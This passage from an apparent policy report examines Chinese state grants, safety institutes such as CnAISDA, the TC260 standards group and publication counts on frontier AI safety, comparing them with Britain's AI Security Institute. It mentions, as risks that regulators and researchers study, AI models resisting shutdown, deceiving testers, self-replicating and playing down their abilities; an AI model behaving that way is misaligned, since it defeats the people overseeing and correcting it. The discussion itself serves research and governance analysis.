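| All three governance and safety topics | 3 × 3 million | 26% |

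The 9 per cent figure is the most reasonable single estimate of the share NSFC set aside for a topic that deals with frontier risk. It probably overstates the amount of frontier-risk research, because applicants did not have to cover every part of a topic. A team could win the alignment grant and work only on recognising fake images. But NSFC could also fund two teams on the same topic, which would raise the share to 17 per cent.

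The classification used in Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) would give a higher figure. It separates alignment, which concerns what a system tends to do, from robustness, which concerns how well it withstands outside disturbance. But it also counts deepfake detection and watermarking as frontier safety research when they involve large models, so it would include the content-identification part of the topic. That part is not counted here because detecting a fake video does not make the model that produced it easier to control.

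Between the two calls, the share for alignment fell from 17 to 9 per cent, while the amount rose from 500,000 to as much as 3 million yuan. If only a third of the second grant went to alignment, the amount doubled. Two calls within a year are too few to show a trend in either direction, and no later NSFC call found in the search repeats the topic.

Concordia also reports that Chinese experts were discussing minimum funding levels for AI safety research in the months before May 2024. None of the calls sets such a minimum.

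### What the larger programmes pay for

NSFC has issued a guide for its programme on explainable and generalisable AI every year since at least 2023. The guides list poor robustness, poor explainability and heavy dependence on data as the problems to solve. The programme could be relevant to frontier safety, because researchers who could read a model's reasoning from its internal workings would have a better chance of detecting deception.

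In the 2025 edition, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated as *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program* (NSFC, 2025), NSFC planned to spend 48 to 60 million yuan on about 15 grants of 400,000 yuan, six of 3 million and three of 8 to 12 million. The 17 topics include the theory of deep learning, brain-inspired AI, virtual cells and the diagnosis of rare diseases. None is about alignment or human oversight, and the only one with "explainable AI methods" in its title is about chemical reactions.

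Other editions of the guide have a similar purpose. *Notice on the Release of the "Guide to the 2023 Annual Projects"* (NSFC, 2023) emphasised medicine, biology, physics and materials science. NSFC stated the same scientific aims in *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2024年度项目指南* (NSFC) and in its 2026 guide. The programme's general research on how neural networks learn may eventually help safety researchers, but NSFC presents it as a way to advance science and support a dominant Chinese position in international competition.

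NSFC can choose to spend much more on a subject. In its 2024 guide to major projects in information science, it planned to fund six projects at up to 15 million yuan each. That maximum is five times the largest alignment grant in the worked example.

MOST's programmes are even larger. The 2022 New Generation AI guide had one task on governance, a study of laws for trustworthy AI. The winning team had to consider whether algorithms are transparent, fair, controllable and accountable, and produce at least 20 legislative proposals, technical standards and reports. This task required no matching money, while most of the applied tasks required at least two yuan from other sources for every yuan of state funding. The grant could have funded legal work on human control of AI, but it did not fund experiments on how to keep that control.

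In 2023 MOST offered 228 million yuan for 19 tasks under its programme on cyberspace security governance. The tasks covered internet addresses, encryption, personal data, the dark web, driverless cars and online opinion. One task was to detect the views of social media users and map their intentions. It had two grants of 2 million yuan each, which together exceed the largest likely alignment grant in NSFC's November 2024 call. Another team had to develop at least ten strategies for spreading information and a platform to test with state departments. MOST's 2023 programme on social governance offered a further 375 million yuan for 25 tasks, including technology for public security.

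These figures show that the state can spend heavily on *anquan* when the term means social stability or network security. But MOST issued both guides in 2023, before the Third Plenum and the first TC260 framework, so they are a baseline and cannot show whether the later warnings changed anything.

### A city that pays models to evolve

In April 2025, Shanghai's science commission and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which also does frontier safety research, offered up to two grants of 500,000 yuan for each of nine technical topics (Shanghai Science and Technology Commission, *关于发布2025年上海市“通用人工智能大模型”基础研究专项指南（第一批）的通知*, 2025). Projects that did well could receive another 1 million yuan.

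The topic on safety risks covers detecting AI-generated content and tracing the model that made it. It would receive at most 1 million of the first 9 million yuan, or 11 per cent. Another topic, on more traceable models, is meant to show where a model's knowledge comes from. None of the nine topics is about alignment or oversight.

The second topic covers models that evolve by themselves through continual learning and feedback from their surroundings, and groups of models that improve together. Seventeen months later, TC260 warned about self-improving AI in Framework 3.0. Shanghai's grants funded a much more modest kind of self-improvement, which a laboratory could study safely, but the call had no topic on how people would keep control of it.

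In *福建省科学技术厅关于组织申报2025年度人工智能产业发展科技专项的通知*, Fujian province's Department of Science and Technology offered two grants of 3 million yuan for making large models easier to deploy. It also offered one safety grant of 2 million yuan for finding weaknesses in models, making them more robust, and protecting data.

| Call | Alignment, oversight or loss of control | Other safety topics | Grants and size |
|---|---|---|---|
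| MOST, New Generation AI, August 2022 | None | Law for trustworthy AI | One or two projects for the task; 472 million yuan across 16 tasks |
| MOST, cyberspace security, 2023 | None | Networks, privacy, online opinion and content | 228 million yuan across 19 tasks |
| NSFC, generative AI, January 2024 | Value and safety alignment | Automatic evaluation, including harmlessness | 6 grants of 500,000 yuan |
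| NSFC, data science and AI, November 2024 | Value and ethics alignment, within a wider topic | Agent evaluation, model weaknesses, copyright, content identification, fairness | 10–15 grants averaging 2–3 million yuan |
| NSFC, explainable AI, January 2025 | None | Robustness and explainability | About 24 grants of 400,000 to 12 million yuan |
| Shanghai, large models, April 2025 | None | Detecting and tracing AI-generated content | Up to 2 grants of 500,000 yuan per topic |

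### No call for research on *shikong*

The search for this table combined the names of NSFC and MOST with the Chinese terms for AI safety, value alignment, alignment and large-model safety. The word *shikong* does not appear in any of the table's five Chinese-language guides, and the translated NSFC guide has no topic on loss of control. However, *shikong* was not a search term, so the search could have missed a call that uses that word but none of the terms searched.

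A call could also fund relevant research under another name, so it matters more that none of the six guides describes the behaviour that TC260 later listed, such as resisting shutdown or deceiving testers. NSFC and MOST issued all their guides in the table before Framework 2.0 added its principle on preventing loss of control, and Framework 3.0 is only about three months old. The absence of *shikong* from these calls is therefore weak evidence of how funders have responded to the latest warnings, but it does show that the concern had not already become a topic with dedicated funding.

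### How China's grants compare with Britain's

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched a public fund specifically for alignment, *The Alignment Project* (AISI, 2025), on 30 July 2025. AISI asked for research on how to stop AI systems from doing things that threaten collective security even when they are trying to, and on how to design systems that don't try in the first place. The first question allows for the possibility that alignment might fail, which neither NSFC call does.

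The fairest comparison is by the size of individual grants. AISI's awards typically range from £50,000 to £1 million (480,000 to 9.6 million yuan, at about 9.6 yuan to the pound), according to the grant-listing website fundsforNGOs (2025).

| | NSFC, January 2024 | NSFC, November 2024 | AISI, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of a grant | 500,000 yuan | 2–3 million yuan on average | Typically 480,000 to 9.6 million yuan |
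| Place of alignment in the call | One of six topics | Part of one of 12 topics | The whole call |
| Who could apply | Senior researchers at registered institutions | The same | Researchers from any field, including newcomers to alignment |

NSFC's first alignment grant would have been near the bottom of AISI's range, and its second would have been well within it. A Chinese team can also do more with the same sum if it pays lower salaries. The two funders therefore differ less in their individual grants than in what they asked for.

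AISI created its fund solely for alignment, while NSFC's call covered AI research in general, so their alignment shares of 100 per cent and 9 per cent don't show how much of its funding each country devotes to the subject. The proper British equivalent to NSFC's call would be a general AI call from a national research council, where alignment might also be a small part. Britain does have a separate grant line for alignment, which the published Chinese calls lack.

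### Private and charitable money

In Britain and the United States, donors fund a good deal of AI safety research outside universities and companies. Carnegie visiting researcher Nick Corvino argued in an essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk on 5 October 2026 that China has very little such funding. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that he described independent safety researchers as having "basically no money" and few full-time jobs to apply for. Ten days later, Brief 30 of Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China, also covered AI safety funding.

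Charitable giving in China is substantial. EconoTimes cites an estimate by Tsinghua University's Institute for Philanthropy and Yishan Data that Chinese charities and Red Cross bodies received 151 billion yuan in money and goods in 2023, about three-quarters of it from companies. Scientific research received 14.6 billion yuan. No published figure shows how much of that, if any, went to frontier safety, but one-thousandth of it would be 14.6 million yuan, almost five times the largest likely alignment grant in NSFC's November 2024 call.

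Independent researchers cannot easily get state funding. Both NSFC alignment calls excluded postdoctoral researchers, students and anyone outside a registered host institution. Under NSFC's 2026 application rules, scientists in China who don't work for a host institution may apply only for general grants and the junior category of young-scientist grants, and they need a host's consent and a written contract with it. A small group that wanted to test models for deception would therefore have to find a university willing to take responsibility for the work.

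Foreign donors face a similar obstacle. According to EconoTimes, China's law on overseas non-governmental organisations allows a foreign nonprofit to run or finance activities in China only if it registers a representative office or works through a Chinese partner that files each temporary activity with the authorities. If it works through a partner, the money must pass through the partner's bank account, and the partner must account for it separately. An American foundation therefore can't simply send money to a few researchers in Beijing, and a university that wants to avoid political trouble may refuse to act as the partner.

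A 2023 amendment to the Charity Law also made the rules for Chinese charities more political, stating that charitable work upholds the leadership of the Communist Party. Corvino thinks the funding structure and the rules on nonprofits favour established institutions, while commercial safety firms depend on paying customers. If so, China could have many researchers who worry about frontier risk but few independent organisations working on it.

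There is some foreign interest. Coefficient Giving, the American funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, was hiring grantmakers with a China background, according to a job notice in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* (May 2026). The notice does not show that any money has reached China, and the grantmakers could just as well fund research on China in Washington.

Companies may provide more than charities do. The technology company Ant runs a research fund with the China Computer Federation that offered support for up to 50 university projects in 2025, according to AntTech's *Explore the 2025 CCF‑Ant Research Fund* (2025). Its subjects include data security, AI, supercomputing, and hardware and software design, but it does not single out frontier risk. The 17 companies that signed the December 2024 safety pledge also promised resources for dedicated safety teams, but Concordia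 AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) does not give amounts. Concordia AI adds that a new state venture fund for emerging technologies could include safety, but expects the fund to focus on development.

### Money that outsiders cannot see

Two of the most likely sources of frontier safety funding are among the hardest to check. The recent New Generation AI rounds could include a task on loss of control that only registered users can read, and a state laboratory could pay for a large safety team from its core budget without issuing a call. The few small alignment grants could therefore mean that China spends little on the problem, or that it funds the work through these less visible sources.

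The earlier Bayes' rule example assumed that outsiders would notice any dedicated grant line. If some grant lines are hidden, finding none is weaker evidence, which the same invented numbers can illustrate.

| Chance that outsiders would see a grant line | Sincere concern | Diplomatic | Hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 45% | 35% |
| 50% | 28% | 38% | 34% |
| 20% | 31% | 35% | 34% |

If the chance of seeing the grant line is 50 per cent, each probability of seeing it is half its earlier value. We would then see a line from a sincere government 30 per cent of the time and none 70 per cent of the time. The chance of seeing none is 95 per cent for a diplomatic government and 85 per cent for a hedging one, which gives the second row. If the chance of seeing the line is only 20 per cent, the search provides almost no evidence.

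The visible calls best fit the hedging reading, since in 2024 NSFC offered both small exploratory grants and a topic within a wider call. But a science foundation with no view on runaway AI might have offered the same funding, because alignment also makes chatbots more useful and easier to censor. The grants are better evidence that some Chinese researchers could get public money for alignment research than that the state had decided to prepare for losing control of AI.

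## Safety institutes, their staff and their powers

A state laboratory can keep its core funding private, but its staff are harder to hide because researchers publish under their own names, speak at conferences and change jobs. Full-time safety researchers would suggest sincere concern about frontier risk, especially if someone had the power to act on their findings.

### How China got a counterpart to the British institute

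CnAISDA began as the project of a few well-connected experts, according to the Carnegie study *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), which draws on dozens of interviews. In November 2023 China attended the AI summit at Bletchley Park in England, where Britain and the United States announced the first government institutes for AI safety. Some leading Chinese experts then wanted one for China. In June 2024 several Chinese panellists at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's conference welcomed the idea, and over the next months rival groups seemed to be bidding for the role. New institutes opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites appeared that were presented as representing a Chinese safety institute.

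CnAISDA's founders launched it in February 2025, at a side event of the Paris AI Action Summit, as a network of existing institutions that each kept a separate identity. The government did not choose one institution over the others. The members include Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation and CAICT. A more surprising member is the China Center for Information Industry Development, a body under MIIT that supports industry associations and has little connection to AI. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative help or advocate for industrial development.

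Much of the network's influence comes from individuals:

- **Andrew Yao**, the Turing Award winner, told the 2024 World AI Conference that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".
- **Xue Lan** advises the State Council and chaired the committee that wrote the 2021 ethics code, with its demand for human control of AI.
- **Fu Ying**, a former vice foreign minister, announced the network in Paris and in an English-language newspaper article.
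- **Zeng Yi**, who has warned of extinction in both New York and Beijing, showed the network's future name, with two words reversed in English, on a slide at the United Nations five months before the launch.

DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* finds that the lack of a Chinese institute had helped to keep China out of important technical discussions on AI safety. Singer and colleagues believe that several of the founders are truly worried about catastrophe, but that the government backed them mainly to gain a role in global governance. The network's website was only in English in 2025, and the network's English name puts safety before development, while its Chinese name puts development first.

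The founders' own worries explain CnAISDA's choice to take up catastrophic risk better than diplomacy does. By early 2025 other governments were losing interest in the subject. When France and India announced their institutes that January, neither discussed whether advanced AI might be hard to control. A Chinese government that only wanted to fit in could also have left the subject out.

The English and Chinese versions of the founders' launch document differ. In English, the founders proposed to "set early warning thresholds" for AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese text calls for early warnings about such systems but does not mention thresholds. This may just be loose translation, but the English proposal is more demanding because a threshold would require someone to measure how close a model had come to it.

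### Existing staff under a new name

Singer and colleagues saw no sign in June 2025 that CnAISDA had staff, research teams or a budget of its own. Its address and telephone number were at Tsinghua. Besides its work abroad, it advised the government but showed few signs of taking on other domestic tasks.

A network like this can list many experts while adding little new work. Suppose eight institutions each list ten researchers who already spend a fifth of their time on frontier risk. The network could advertise 80 experts, but they would do the work of 16 full-time staff, and its launch would not have added to that work. Hiring by the member institutions is therefore a better measure of commitment than the length of the membership list.

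The arrangement had changed little by July 2026. In *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance still called CnAISDA a "collaborative network" and mentioned neither staff nor a budget. The dialogue took place during the World AI Conference and drew more than 70 people, including members of delegations from Britain, the United States and India, and science officials from foreign embassies. Yao listed "long-horizon loss of control" among three main risks of frontier AI, and his colleagues presented work on testing for danger. Participants also discussed what role AI safety institutes should have, so CnAISDA's role may still have been unsettled.

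### The institutions that do the work

The Shanghai AI Laboratory probably has the strongest technical team in the network. It trains large models itself, so its engineers have experience that outside testers lack. They can save copies of a model at different stages of training, look at its internal activity and see how safety training changes what the model can do. The laboratory also has a safety programme that covers robots and methods for interpreting models.

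The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which Zeng founded in February 2025, acts as a safety institute for the capital. Singer and colleagues report that it appears to evaluate Chinese models. Zeng is also a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, so even the institute's director is not full time. Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, with Xue as dean and Fu as honorary dean, mostly studies policy. Asia Society names it among the foreign ministry's outside advisers.

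CAICT is closer to government than the university institutes because it belongs to MIIT. According to AI Safety in China, it added deception and loss of control to the intended scope of its safety tests in February 2026, but the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only part of that scope. CAICT has usually published results without naming the developers, which limits the pressure on companies that do badly.

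There is no verified figure for how many people at the four institutions mainly study or test for dangerous capabilities. Total headcount is a poor substitute, because most people at a model-building laboratory may never work on safety, and CAICT also studies telecoms and industry. Concordia AI, which is outside the state, is a small example of growth. In spring 2026 it announced that seven people would join over the coming months to work on research, events and safety testing.

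### A standards group with police and cybersecurity officials

The clearest change since Carnegie's study is in standards. On 20 March 2026 TC260 announced a working group for AI safety, known as WG9, and began recruiting member organisations, as Trivium China's *China establishes dedicated working group for AI safety standards* (2026) reports. Before that, the committee had handled AI safety in a group that also covered quantum computing. WG9's leaders come from five institutions:

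| Position | Person | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Zhou Bowen | Shanghai AI Laboratory, which Zhou directs |
| Vice-chair | Zhang Zhen | CNCERT, the national cybersecurity emergency team |
| Vice-chair | Wei Kai | CAICT |
| Vice-chair | Sheng Xiaobao | Third Research Institute of the Ministry of Public Security |
| Vice-chair | Hou Yuanwei | China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center |

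Zhou and Wei work for member institutions of CnAISDA. The other three work for bodies that deal with cyberattacks, policing and the security of information technology. They may be more used to looking for intruders than for a model that hides its abilities, and could steer the group towards that narrower kind of security work. But the police ministry can enforce rules, which no scientist in CnAISDA can do.

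At the group's first meeting, on 31 March, its chair, Zhou, called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". Four days later, TC260 published six priorities for 2026. AI Safety in China lists them as the grading of AI applications, an assessment of how mature an organisation's safety work is, chatbots that imitate people, agents, guardrails, and data protection. Work on agents and guardrails could help prevent loss of control, but none of the six is specifically about frontier risk.

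The maturity assessment shows how CnAISDA's members can influence policy at home. At the network's event in July, a researcher from Zhou's laboratory presented a model for assessing the maturity of AI safety work, a subject already on TC260's list. Experts can thus discuss an idea with foreigners in one role and help turn it into a Chinese standard in another. Such a standard would be voluntary at first, but it could become much more powerful if the CAC used it in the security assessments it already requires of large-model developers.

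### Was "Where is China's safety institute?" the wrong question?

In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at the Asia Society, argues that China is building a distributed network rather than a single institute like Britain's. He thinks foreigners have been looking for the wrong kind of organisation. The Shanghai AI Laboratory develops technical methods for testing models, while Tsinghua and Zeng's institute work out which risks to test for and how other countries might accept the results. CAICT and TC260 handle standards. Triolo says China governs semiconductors, quantum technology and biotechnology in a similar way, through overlapping institutions that combine research, industrial policy and standards.

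China has specialised safety institutions, though no central one. They amount to a national system only if one can act on what another finds. If researchers at the Shanghai laboratory suspected that Alibaba was about to release a model that resists shutdown, they would first need Alibaba's permission to test it. Triolo acknowledges that there is little public evidence that the laboratory has legal authority to demand rivals' models before release. If the researchers got access and confirmed the problem, they could warn the CAC, but nothing public suggests that their findings automatically affect its decisions. The CAC could refuse to approve a public chatbot, but it would have a weaker legal basis for stopping Alibaba from publishing the model's weights, because current rules exempt open releases.

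After an open release, the missing power matters less because anyone can download and test the model, but by then nobody can recall every copy.

Triolo adds that the Shanghai laboratory has a conflict of interest because it develops models, does some commercial work and could also judge its competitors. Alibaba might reasonably hesitate to give it an unreleased model. The state could solve this with a separate testing team and strict confidentiality rules, but that arrangement would start to look like the central institute that Triolo says China has chosen not to build.

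Alvin Wang Graylin, who attended the same conference and wrote another part of the same publication, was less impressed. Contacts close to the regulators told Graylin that "safety" in practice means security and control of information. Developers generally saw safety as complying with rules, and loss of control was largely absent from their priorities, though some safety institutions were paying it more attention. The two accounts are compatible, since Triolo mostly describes the institutes while Graylin describes companies and regulators. Together they suggest that concern about runaway AI is strongest among staff at the institutes, who have less power to act on it than companies or regulators do.

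Both writers relied partly on private conversations at a conference where Xi had just made AI safety a theme. People who go there to discuss safety are probably more worried than the average official, so Triolo's impression of a fast-growing community may overstate the community's influence.

### The British comparison

Britain's AI Security Institute is the obvious comparison for staffing, although sources differ on its headcount. Its *About* page lists more than 100 technical staff, as well as policy, operations and strategy teams. A *New York Times* report from May 2026, republished as The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), gives a total of roughly 100 employees. The institute works mainly on frontier risk, and its staff can earn up to £145,000 a year.

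The institute has a budget of £66 million a year, and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million in October 2026. According to *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025), the institute's technical team had tested more than 30 leading models by the end of 2025. The team had also looked for early signs that AI could copy itself and for ways to catch models that play down their abilities, both of which bear directly on loss of control.

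Britain's institute has an advantage in staff but lacks legal power. It cannot stop a release, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that it cannot force a company to share a model and depends on goodwill. In September 2026 the White House asked leading American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them. The institute regained access after 17 days. The *Times* reported that its researchers do not learn how companies train their top models.

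| Body | Where it sits | Full-time staff on frontier risk | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| CnAISDA | Network with its contact point at Tsinghua | No dedicated staff seen in 2025 | Nothing |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-supported, with some commercial work | No verified figure | No known power over rivals |
| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | Chinese Academy of Sciences | No verified figure | No known power |
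| Institute for AI International Governance | Tsinghua University | No verified figure | Nothing; it advises officials |
| CAICT | MIIT | No verified figure | No known power to block a release |
| CAC | Party and state regulator | No verified figure | Security assessments and filing before a public launch |
| UK AI Security Institute | British science ministry | More than 100 technical staff | Nothing; developers give access voluntarily |

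The CAC can keep a chatbot off the Chinese market but focuses mostly on content, while the British institute has specialists in frontier risk but must ask companies for access. Beijing could therefore do a great deal without copying Britain if the CAC required tests for dangerous capabilities and paid skilled people to check them. Another difficulty, according to Asia Society, is that Chinese testers do not seem to work as closely with developers as American testers do. They also do not appear to have the links with biosecurity experts and the police that would let them test models in secret.

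An institute's budget is a poor measure of national concern. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation will receive about $10 million this year, compared with £66 million (about $88 million) for Britain's institute. These budgets leave out the many researchers at American companies and non-profits, so few people would conclude that Britain does nearly nine times as much work on AI safety as the United States. A fair judgement of China would also have to count people at companies and universities.

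### Does a network count against sincere concern?

A government that wanted a seat at international meetings, or wanted to prepare cheaply, would probably set up a network of existing staff. So would a Chinese government that was worried about AI safety and handled it the way it handles other strategic technologies. Canada, France and India also chose networks.

If Triolo is right that China usually handles such problems through networks, CnAISDA's network form is very weak evidence about whether the government is sincerely worried. Invented numbers can illustrate this. Say a sincerely worried government would choose a network 80 per cent of the time, and a diplomatic or hedging one 90 per cent of the time. If the three readings start out equally likely, learning that China chose a network lowers the probability of sincere concern from 33 to 31 per cent. If China normally set up a central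 agency instead, a worried government might choose a network only 30 per cent of the time. With the 90 per cent figure unchanged, the same news would then lower the probability to 14 per cent.

The apparent lack of a budget is more informative, because the state could have given a network its own money and staff. However, the state may be paying the members directly through core budgets that outsiders cannot see. The evidence on powers is firmer, because developers need to know which legal demands they must meet. The gap that Asia Society found between expertise and authority remained two years after the Third Plenum. This makes it less likely that the leadership sees loss of control as an urgent concern, although the United States has not settled who should evaluate frontier models either.

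Asia Society thinks the US-China dialogue might force Beijing to concentrate testing in a smaller group of CnAISDA's members and give them more authority. A network built largely for diplomacy would then have produced a real domestic institution. The security ministries might also want control of any new body and, if they got it, might direct its work towards the spies and political rumours that most worry Chen Yixin.

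Two legal scholars at Tongji University in Shanghai, Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, have proposed a permanent centre where regulators, companies and safety experts would work together to assess the risks of open models. They wrote that China lacks adequate ways to assess these models or track their spread. According to AI Safety in China, they do not think open models urgently need regulation yet, but warn that a jump in capabilities could quickly change that.

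## What Chinese researchers publish on frontier safety

Chinese researchers publish far more on frontier safety than they did three years ago. For its spring 2024 report, Concordia AI counted nearly 15 technical papers a month over the previous six months, up from six a month in the seven months before. For its latest report, released on 14 July 2026, it counted around 36 papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, according to EconoTimes.

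On these figures, monthly output has risen more than ninefold since 2023. The increase clearly shows that some researchers have the means to work on frontier safety, which is the weakest test of a research priority. It is harder to tell whether frontier safety takes up a larger share of Chinese AI research, and harder still to tell whether the state played any part in the increase.

### What counts as a frontier safety paper

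Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks research trends, points out that AI safety has no authoritative journal, no category of its own in the main research repositories and no widely accepted boundary. Anyone counting safety papers therefore has to decide first which papers qualify.

Concordia's staff wrote the rules for counting Chinese papers. In 2024 they collected published papers and preprints (papers posted before peer review) with a substantial contribution from Chinese authors. A paper had to study either a large general-purpose model or an AI model for scientific research. Concordia excluded work on military weapons, data security and the protection of model weights, along with many safety papers that used smaller models. It sorted the rest into alignment, robustness, evaluation, interpretability (explaining what happens inside a model) and "systemic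 safety", which covers topics ranging from cyberattacks to watermarks.

These rules cover a fairly wide range of harms but strictly limit the kind of model. A paper on watermarking a large chatbot's output counts, while a paper on deception in a small model may not.

"Chinese" is also a loose term here. One of the leading groups in the 2024 report was at Microsoft Research Asia, which belongs to an American company, and researchers based in the United States did the safety work that Concordia credited to ByteDance Research. Papers like these are weak evidence of the Chinese government's priorities.

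Concordia also lists the leading groups in the field. In 2024, a group qualified if one of its researchers was among the last two or three authors, who usually guide a project, on at least three frontier safety papers. Eleven groups qualified, down from 13 in October 2023, because Concordia had tightened the requirement. The 2026 report names 28 key groups, 20 of them at universities. If the requirement was still three papers, some of that increase came simply from researchers publishing more overall.

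Concordia has some stake in the result, because it wants more safety research in China and wrote a risk framework with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the most prominent group in its count. But it made its 2024 dataset public, so a sceptic can check the papers and exclude any that don't belong.

### How much of the growth is just more AI research?

The 58 per cent rise from June 2025 to April 2026 compares only two months, which is weak evidence of a trend. Researchers tend to post papers around conference deadlines, and monthly counts also vary by chance. If papers appeared at random times, the rise would probably reflect real growth, but that growth could be anywhere from about 4 to 140 per cent.

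The whole field was growing too. *Whose Safety?* (2026) classifies papers from major machine-learning and AI ethics conferences worldwide. Safety papers rose from 580 (4.0 per cent of accepted papers) in 2024 to 1,282 (6.4 per cent) in 2025. Those shares imply that the conferences accepted about 14,500 papers in 2024 and 20,000 in 2025, an increase of roughly 38 per cent. The table applies the growth rates for safety papers and for all accepted papers to Concordia's June 2025 count.

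| Growth after June 2025 | Chinese frontier safety papers in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| None | 36 |
| As fast as all accepted conference papers (38% a year) | 47 |
| Concordia's actual count | 57 |
| As fast as safety papers worldwide (121% a year) | 70 |

Ordinary growth in AI research would explain about half of the rise, and chance could explain the other ten papers. The comparison is rough because conference papers appear months after they are written and the worldwide rates come from 2024 and 2025. A count of all Chinese AI papers in the same two months would be a better baseline. The latest figures alone do not show that frontier safety is taking a larger share of Chinese research.

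The earlier figures are better evidence that frontier safety's share of Chinese AI research grew. Between early 2024 and June 2025, Concordia's count rose from about 15 papers a month to 36. If it had grown at 38 per cent a year, it would have reached only about 23. The share therefore very likely grew in that period, unless Concordia loosened its rules for counting papers between reports.

But TC260's frameworks cannot have started this growth, because Chinese output had more than doubled by spring 2024, before either the Third Plenum decision or Framework 1.0. Safety papers at the international conferences also began to rise before then, from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024. Chinese researchers seem to have joined a worldwide boom at about the same time as everyone else.

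### A much wider count

ETO's independent count, which uses a far broader definition, found 6,772 AI safety articles from 2019 to 2024 with at least one author at a Chinese organisation, an average of 94 a month. Concordia, using narrower rules, counted nearly 15 a month in early 2024. The gap is a good reason not to combine numbers from different counts into one trend.

| | China | United States |
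|---|---|---|
| AI safety articles, 2019–2024 | 6,772 | 11,829 |
| Growth over the period | 365% | 66% |
| Share of the world's AI safety articles | 12% | 21% |
| Citations per article | 35.5 | 48.1 |

China's article output is growing much faster, from a smaller base. That growth may partly explain the lower citation figure, because a larger share of China's articles are recent and other researchers have had less time to cite them.

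China's share of AI safety research looks small compared with its share of AI research as a whole. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) puts China at about 36 per cent of all AI publications in 2025 and the United States at 12 per cent. China's figure is about three times its 12 per cent share of safety articles. This comparison overstates the gap, because China's share of all AI publications was lower in the years ETO covers, but even in 2015, after a five-year decline, it was 17 per cent. The United States, by contrast, has a much larger share of safety articles than of AI publications in general.

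The count leaves out articles published only in Chinese, as ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* explains. This omission probably matters more for law and policy than for machine learning, where Chinese scientists usually write in English. The same analysis estimates that safety made up only about 2 per cent of AI research worldwide, even after growing 312 per cent between 2018 and 2023. A small share is therefore normal, though China's seems smaller than most people would expect from a country that publishes so much.

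### Which subjects are growing

In spring 2024, alignment was the most common subject in Concordia's dataset. Interpretability was relatively rare, partly because much interpretability research uses models too small for Concordia to count. Chinese evaluations had begun to test for more than offensive or biased output. Researchers at Tianjin University, for example, had built a test for power-seeking and self-awareness. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's alignment benchmark, FLAMES, covered harmlessness and Chinese values such as harmony, so "alignment" in these counts can include work unrelated to runaway AI.

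A later sample gives some idea of what has changed. AI Safety in China picked out 13 technical papers that Chinese researchers had published between June and September 2025. Sorted by the main problem each one addresses, judging from the newsletter's summaries and the papers' titles, they look like this:

| Main problem | Papers | What they study |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse, including removal of safeguards | 5 | Dangerous proteins, malicious retraining, deleting hazardous knowledge |
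| Interpretability | 3 | How jailbreaks work inside a model, safety features, deceptive instructions |
| Loss of control | 3 | Self-replication, agents that change as they learn, guarantees against extreme threats |
| Alignment | 1 | Training a model to become safer as it becomes more capable |
| Attacks on agents | 1 | Testing AI agents that search the web |

Interpretability is no longer rare in this sample, and loss of control is equally common. However, the newsletter's editors chose papers they found interesting, which could easily have favoured unusual subjects. The Shanghai AI Laboratory took part in three of the 13 papers, two of them about loss of control, while EconoTimes reports that the lab co-authored only about one in ten of the papers in Concordia's 2026 report. The sample may well exaggerate how much Chinese researchers work on loss of control.

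The newsletter's more recent selections follow the same pattern. In 2026, *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* covered papers on agent security, interpretability and AI for science. Agents and interpretability are the areas most likely to have grown since 2024, but the growth can't be measured without comparable totals for each subject.

According to AI Safety in China's summary, CAICT's November 2025 report found that Chinese evaluations focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign ones tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions.

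### Red and yellow lines in Shanghai

The largest piece of Chinese work on frontier risk comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, although safety isn't the lab's stated focus. According to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a guide to institutions that do the work of a safety institute, the lab mainly aims to support China's AI industry and make technical advances.

Its safety programme starts from a principle it calls the AI-45° Law, which holds that safety should keep pace with capability. The name refers to the diagonal on a graph of capability against safety, which developers should stay near. The principle is hard to apply because there is no common unit for measuring the two, and changing the scale of either axis would move a model closer to the line or further away.

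*Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) makes a more practical proposal based on "red lines" and "yellow lines". A red line marks an unacceptable danger, and a yellow line gives early warning that a model's abilities are approaching it. Models below the yellow line need only basic testing, while more capable ones need stricter safeguards. The proposal is meant to extend existing approaches, such as Anthropic's policies for tying precautions to its models' abilities.

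In July 2025, the laboratory worked with Concordia to turn this into a risk framework. To set the lines between its green, yellow and red zones, researchers ask where someone will use the model, who or what might cause harm, and which abilities would make the harm possible. A model in the green zone can go into normal use with monitoring. One in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model is in the red zone, its makers should stop developing or releasing it until they have reduced the risk.

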